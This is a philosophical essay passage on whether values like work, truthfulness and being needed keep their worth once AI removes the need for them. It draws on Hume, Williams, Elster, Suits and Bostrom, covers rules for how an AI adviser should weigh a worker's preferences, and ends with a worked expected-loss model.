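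The same reversal would improve the lottery question. One version asks a group of warehouse workers whether they would stay if food were free. The other asks them to imagine that they have always had free food and never had a job, and offers them the same shifts. Suppose 73% would stay (log-odds of 1) but only 12% would start (log-odds of −2). If attachment to the present raises the log-odds of staying as much as it lowers the log-odds of starting, the average, −0.5, reflects the work itself, and attachment accounts for the difference of 1.5 in each direction. About 38% would then choose the work if they were used to neither life.

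### Predicting a self that has changed

People also have to guess how they will feel after their circumstances change. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that young academics expected to be much happier for years if they won a permanent post than if they were turned down. But academics who had already been turned down were about as happy as those who had won a post. People seem to overlook how well they adapt.

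People can misjudge their future preferences as well as their feelings. George Loewenstein and David Adler (1995) asked students to imagine owning a mug and predict what price they would sell it for. Once the students had the mug, they wanted more for it than they had predicted. A worker who has never had her mornings free might similarly underestimate how reluctant she would be to give them up.

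Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked people about changes in their values, in research with more than 19,000 participants. At every age, people expected their values to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the last ten. Some of the older people may have exaggerated how different they used to be. But if the finding is right, someone who says she would "always" want to work is probably telling us mainly about her present values.

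We might check such predictions against what lottery winners did. In the Gallup poll, 44% said they would stop working, but a much smaller share of the winners surveyed by Arvey and colleagues had stopped. Those winners' prizes were on average much smaller than the $10 million in the Gallup question, though, so the poll's respondents may have predicted more accurately than this comparison suggests. People do seem to overestimate how readily they would change jobs, since Swedish winners changed employers no more often than anyone else. The Gallup question also left out shorter hours and unpaid leave, which many winners chose. The proper test would be to ask ticket holders what they would do and then follow the ones who win.

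### What asking can add to watching

Hypothetical answers contain some information about later choices. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which AI interviews about investing helped predict what people chose in a survey eight months later.

Questions can also separate things that always occur together in life, as in the comparisons of short fragments that Skalse and colleagues analysed. An interviewer can ask the worker to imagine a morning of lifting boxes with nothing to follow, which no employer could offer her. She may still picture the wage and the dinner, like people who consider what would happen next when they judge clips, but the interviewer can at least ask what she imagined.

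Talking is also behaviour, so an observer still has to assume something about how a worker's answers relate to what she wants. That assumption is easier to check when different answers predict different actions. If she says she stays for her colleagues, the observer can see what she does when they move to the late shift. If she says she likes drivers to be able to rely on her, the observer can look at her attendance in a week with no deliveries. The observer would not have thought of either test from her attendance record alone.

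## Whether a value that has lost its purpose still counts

Good evidence could let us predict that the man who saves string will go on saving it all his life. Whether anyone should keep supplying him with string, or teach his grandchildren to save it, is a separate question. A readiness to fight over insults could persist after the last herd was gone without deserving any encouragement, and a value that was worth keeping can fade within a generation.

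### Hume on justice without scarcity

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that a virtue can lose its authority when it loses its use. He imagined that nature gave everyone more than they could want, so that nobody needed clothes, houses or farms. He thought people would be even kinder and friendlier than they are now, but nobody would have thought of justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property and promises. If you took my apple, I could just reach for another, so calling the first one mine would be an "idle ceremonial".

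Hume observed that people leave air and water in common where both are plentiful. Clean air has since become scarce in many cities, and governments have restricted who may pollute it, as he would have expected. He added that perfectly kind people would have no use for promises, because each would help the others anyway, and that nobody blames a shipwreck survivor for grabbing whatever floats. He concluded that making justice totally useless would "suspend its obligation upon mankind".

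Some goods would stay scarce however much the machines produced. Only one person can be the fastest packer in the warehouse, and a friend who spends an hour listening to one person can't spend it listening to another. Hume's assumption of abundance is therefore impossible to meet for status, and people would still need rules about taking turns, competing fairly and giving credit. His argument suggests that justice would shift to the goods that remain scarce. Stealing the credit for someone's song would matter as much as ever, even if stealing a loaf of bread became trivial.

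Promises also help people predict what others will do, a use he overlooked. A perfectly kind neighbour who has agreed to meet you at noon might stop on the way to help someone needier, so you would still want to know whether to wait.

Hume's imaginary people also differ from anyone alive when AI removes a need, because they never had justice to begin with. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would look after his orchard, and fruit then becomes free. On Hume's account, nobody can demand that she prune the trees for the sake of the harvest. But she may still want to keep her word to him, and free fruit gives her no reason to stop wanting that. Hume's argument is about what people may require of each other, so it doesn't settle how much weight to give something she already cares about.

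### Values that people cannot treat as tools

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams argued that truthfulness is useful only among people who value it for its own sake. Everyone gains when people share what they know, but each person sometimes gains more by lying. If people told the truth only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on what others said.

Williams was a leading critic of utilitarianism, so it looks odd that he defended the intrinsic value of truth by its instrumental value, as Queloz (2018) points out in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*. Queloz developed the idea in a 2021 book, which he summarises in *Précis of The Practical Origins of Ideas*. He calls a practice "self-effacingly functional" if it works only because people's motives for it don't depend on whether it is useful on a given occasion. People can learn that a practice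 works this way and still value it for its own sake. They may even become more committed, since they can see that caring about truth for itself is necessary for the practice to work and that nobody has tricked them into it.

If machines could check every statement the moment someone made it, nobody would need honest speakers to get accurate information. We should expect people to go on valuing truthfulness for a while, because their motives never depended on checking whether it was useful. But Williams's defence of truthfulness, which relies on our need for honest speakers, would lose one of its premises.

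Queloz suggests finding out how much of a practice's defence remains by imagining a simple society, changing its conditions one at a time, and seeing when the practice would become pointless. With perfect fact-checking, a wife could learn from a machine that her husband had gambled away their savings. She might still want him to tell her himself, because the machine cannot confide in her, so one need for truthfulness would remain after another had gone. Queloz also warns that practices that seem useless may have functions nobody suspected, so failing to find a function is weak evidence that there isn't one. But he doesn't think people should keep every practice. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2024), he argues that losing a concept can matter as much to moral progress as gaining one.

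When a value loses its function, that seems to matter more for whether to teach it than for whether to respect it in someone who already has it. The warehouse worker prides herself on being reliable, and the warehouse ran well because people like her didn't ask each morning whether reliability was worth it. If machines take over the loading, her reason for caring about reliability stays the same. Her daughter has no such attachment yet, so the case for raising her to be at a gate by six depends on whether it would benefit her or anyone else.

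### Wants that make a constraint bearable

Simply respecting whatever people have come to want would also be a mistake. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, asks why going without them should then count as no loss to him. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, and Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. A worker who has never been able to afford free time might sincerely say that only idlers want it.

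A want can fit a person's circumstances without being adaptive in this sense. Elster separates adaptation from learning, in which someone tries a thing and discovers what it is like. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he still prefers the city after returning to the farm, he has probably learned something, but if he prefers whichever place he is in, he is adapting. Elster also doesn't count people as adapting in this sense when they deliberately train themselves to enjoy what they have, as the Stoics advised. They tend to see more good in what is available, whereas the fox sees less good in what he can't have.

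He offers two tests. The first is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If she wants to work and can, but knows she can also stay at home, then necessity isn't shaping her desire. Free food would give the worker this freedom. But the test shows only that necessity no longer sustains the desire, which could persist out of habit for some months.

The second test is whether a preference between the remaining options has reversed. Elster thinks losing an option might make someone indifferent between others, but shouldn't reverse a clear preference. When the fox gives up on grapes, he has no reason to change his mind about raspberries and strawberries. Elster also imagines a free man who would rather be free than a prisoner in a camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

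One objection is that every value was formed under some constraint, so if limited choice discredits one value, it discredits them all. People fall in love with someone from among the few hundred they have met, and they love the songs of the country they grew up in. Elster has only a partial answer, because he admits that he has no general criterion for an autonomous want. But he objects only to wants that exist because something was out of reach and that ease the pain of missing it by belittling it. Love for a spouse need not be like this, since a husband can love his wife without thinking less of the women he never met.

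Giving people the option they lacked often makes it unnecessary to decide whether the value still counts. If the worker disparaged free time only to make its absence bearable, she no longer needs to once she has free time, and the disparagement should weaken, though she may not enjoy the process. Elster argues that the Industrial Revolution could have been good even if it left people less satisfied, provided that their frustration came from wanting more than they had dared to want before. He adds that contentment from resignation may score the same on any measure as contentment from getting what one freely wants. A survey showing that the worker was happier before the free food would therefore not prove that somebody should take the food away.

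### Games and deep redundancy

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a Utopia without scarcity of any kind, where nobody needed to do anything, and argued that games would be the only worthwhile activity left. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid it because she wants to play golf.

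By Suits' definition, packing boxes that nobody needs would become a game. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, quotes an unpublished sequel in which Suits lets new Utopians act out their old jobs as "occupational methadone" until they are ready for better games. Suits expected some of them to die of boredom first. Yorke replies that they could also learn to live with boredom, so games and suicide are not the only options. The contentment of most retired people supports Yorke's view, although retirement leaves plenty of obstacles in place. Yorke also doubts that anyone can call Utopian games the ideal life, because they would belong to a culture so unlike ours that we cannot know what playing them would be like.

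Suits's Utopia may not allow games. Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, note that Suits requires the rules of a game to impose inefficiency, which he defines as using more of a limited resource than the goal requires. No resource is limited in Utopia, so a golfer who could have a computer put the ball in the hole instantly wastes nothing by using a slower method. Suits answered that games create their own scarcity, as when poker limits a deck to four aces. But winning at poker means winning by the rules, so the rules don't forbid a more efficient way of winning, and again they impose no inefficiency.

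Erspamer and Ridge suggest a fix that Thomas Hurka proposed in 2019. In Hurka's version, players accept the rules because they value the difficulty itself, and a hole-in-one is hard even with unlimited time and golf balls. If he is right, the worker's pride in being fast could survive as a kind of sport, but her wish to spare the drivers a wait could not, because there would be no drivers.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "post-instrumental" for a condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, which Bostrom thinks people could meet with a culture of hobbies, art, sport and conversation. Deep redundancy undermines many of those hobbies too. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots conditioned their muscles overnight,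 or to study if a machine could write a language into their brains. Someone who runs for her health would lose her reason to run, much as the worker who worked only to buy food lost her reason to work.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, and that AI could set people absorbing tasks, which he calls artificial purpose. He also considers Thaddeus Metz's theory, on which a meaningful life has to produce something good. If machines do everything better, nobody's effort adds anything, but Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh such compensations against the missing meaning, which we would have to do before deciding that the exchange was worth it.

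Some values could gain importance from the change. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, mentions "quiet" values, such as honouring ancestors and keeping up traditions, which more pressing concerns now crowd out. The man who saves string for his grandmother's sake might have more time for it. A learner that weighted each value as people do today would underrate these values.

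### Wanting to be needed

Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes Utopians who cannot bear to think that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than computer-made ones, and eventually outlaw the computers.

These people want somebody to need what they do, and they can't get that from a game. The worker who packed medicine for an island had a terminal value of this kind, and she lost what she valued when a machine took over the deliveries.

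The company could make her feel needed again by telling her, falsely, that the machine had broken down. If that feeling was all she wanted, as it seems to have been for the charity volunteer who was satisfied with an "illusion of being useful", the lie would work until she found out. But if she wanted to help the islanders, the lie would give her nothing she valued and keep her from looking elsewhere.

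An honest arrangement is harder to assess. According to Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, Bostrom suggests that a friend could give us a purpose by needing a favour from us in particular. Suppose the worker's neighbour decides to eat only bread she has baked, so that he really will go hungry without her. She knows he took on this need for her sake and could drop it tomorrow. She may come to feel that the purpose of her baking is to let him help her.

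Other needs call for a particular person without being invented for that purpose. The Independent's account of Bostrom's book lists a child's drawing for its parents among the few things that AI could not do better. The parents want a picture from their child, so a better one would not replace it. Friends want each other's company in the same way. This reason for preferring a particular person has limits, since Bostrom thinks an AI might be a better parent than any human. If so, a mother who insisted on raising her child herself would do the child some slight harm, even though the child loves her.

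The wish to be needed also depends on someone else lacking something. Nobody should keep the islanders short of medicine so that the worker can go on packing it, and she would probably be horrified at the idea. Her wish counts, but less than the islanders' interest in having enough medicine. We can admit that she has lost something without concluding that anyone should have prevented it. A town that no longer needs its firefighters could still thank them and ask what else they would like to do for it, without pretending that it needs them to fight fires.

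### Whose preferences a learner should serve

Suppose an AI system has to advise on closing the warehouse. The worker wants it to stay open, but if it closed, she would probably come to love her free mornings within a year. The system needs a rule for deciding which of her preferences to serve, and people have proposed several.

The system could go by what she wants now. But she has never had free mornings, so her opinion of them may be a guess or sour grapes. A defender of the rule can answer that overruling people whenever the system suspects their motives is more dangerous than sometimes helping them make a mistake. The system could also tell her what it expects and ask again.

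In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious rule called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agreed. But the answer may depend on what the imagined person learns first, and how much. Elster makes a related point about real experience. People who spent every second year of childhood in the country would choose better between country and city, but would have "less substance as persons". A version of the worker who knew every possible life perfectly might no longer be recognisably her. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this, because the AI would do little where the extrapolated wishes diverge. Small corrections are much safer than large ones. For example, if the worker wants the warehouse open only because she thinks the free food will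 stop, the system can show her the contract.

A third rule is to satisfy the preferences she will have after the change. It would favour closing the warehouse, since she will be glad of it later. But it would also favour anything else that changed her enough to approve of it. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, observes that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that the two match. Zinke thinks changing the preference is sometimes right, so the rule's defenders could keep a restricted version. They could count a later preference only if it came from experience, without anyone having engineered it, and would survive a return to the old conditions. Elster's labourer who still prefers the city after going back to the farm would pass. An addict's preference might also survive the return, so the second condition is not enough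 without the first.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than preferences, and that the people it affects could negotiate and agree on those standards. People who disagree about the worth of work might still agree that an adviser must consult workers before a closure and must never lie to them about whether anyone needs what they make. Elster raised two doubts about a similar ideal, Jürgen Habermas's hope that free discussion would lead to unanimous agreement. Agreement can take longer than the decision allows, and people may conform just because disagreeing is uncomfortable. A town might agree that everyone should work even though most of its people privately want to stop. Secret ballots and regular reviews would help with the pressure to conform. Time is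 less of a problem because people can usually agree on how to decide sooner than on what is valuable.

These rules conflict most when a decision would be hard to reverse. If the warehouse could close for a year and then reopen, the worker could try life with and without her job there, and her present, better-informed and later preferences might converge.

### Choosing while the answer is uncertain

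Somebody may have to decide before anyone knows whether work is a terminal value for her. Let *q* be the probability that it is. There are three options:

- Abolish the job. If work is terminal for her, she loses it. We count that loss as 2, so the expected loss is 2*q*.
- Compel her to work, for instance by making food depend on attendance again. If work is not terminal, she spends her days on something she has no reason to do. We count that loss as 1, so the expected loss is 1 − *q*.
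- Leave the job open to her without requiring it. This costs *c* whether or not work is terminal, because machines could run the warehouse more cheaply.

The choice should stay open when *c* is less than both 2*q* and 1 − *q*, so *q* must be between *c*/2 and 1 − *c*. No such *q* exists if *c* is two thirds or more. The table uses *c* = 0.2.

| Probability that work is terminal | Loss from abolishing | Loss from compelling | Loss from leaving it open | Best option |
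|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | Abolish |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Leave it open |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Leave it open |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Compel |

In this calculation, *q* is a prediction, and evidence about her behaviour bears on it. The 2 is a judgement of how much it matters if she loses something she values for its own sake, and no experiment can measure that. We might set it above 1 because a demolished warehouse is harder to restore than a rule is to repeal. Someone who thought her attachment was sour grapes might set it at 0.5. The loss from abolition would then be only 0.15 when *q* is 0.3, which is less than the loss from leaving the job open.

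The last row is wrong. If work is almost certainly terminal for her, she will work without being forced, so compulsion avoids only the burden of offering a choice. The calculation also treats being forced as harmless in itself. If compulsion does harm *k* to everyone subjected to it, its expected loss is 1 − *q* + *k*. Once *k* is at least as large as *c*, compulsion never has a lower expected loss than leaving the job open, whatever *q* is.

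Another advantage of leaving the job open, rather than abolishing it, is that her choices then provide evidence about *q*, at least once habit has had time to wear off.

But a share *d* of what she valued in her work may disappear when nobody needs the work done. The open job then loses 2*qd* + *c*, and it beats abolition only if *c* is less than 2*q*(1 − *d*). With *q* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.2, abolition loses 1.2. If three quarters of the value depended on the need, the open job loses 1.1 and is barely worth keeping. If all of it did, the open job loses 1.4, which is worse than abolition, because the company pays to keep the workplace open after everything she valued in the work is gone.

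Forcing her to pack boxes would not bring that value back either, since it doesn't make anybody need them. It might bring back her colleagues, if she missed their company, but a calculation for one worker leaves out the losses of colleagues who would rather leave. If she valued being needed, the 0.2 would be better spent on helping her find people who want something from her that they would not accept from a machine.
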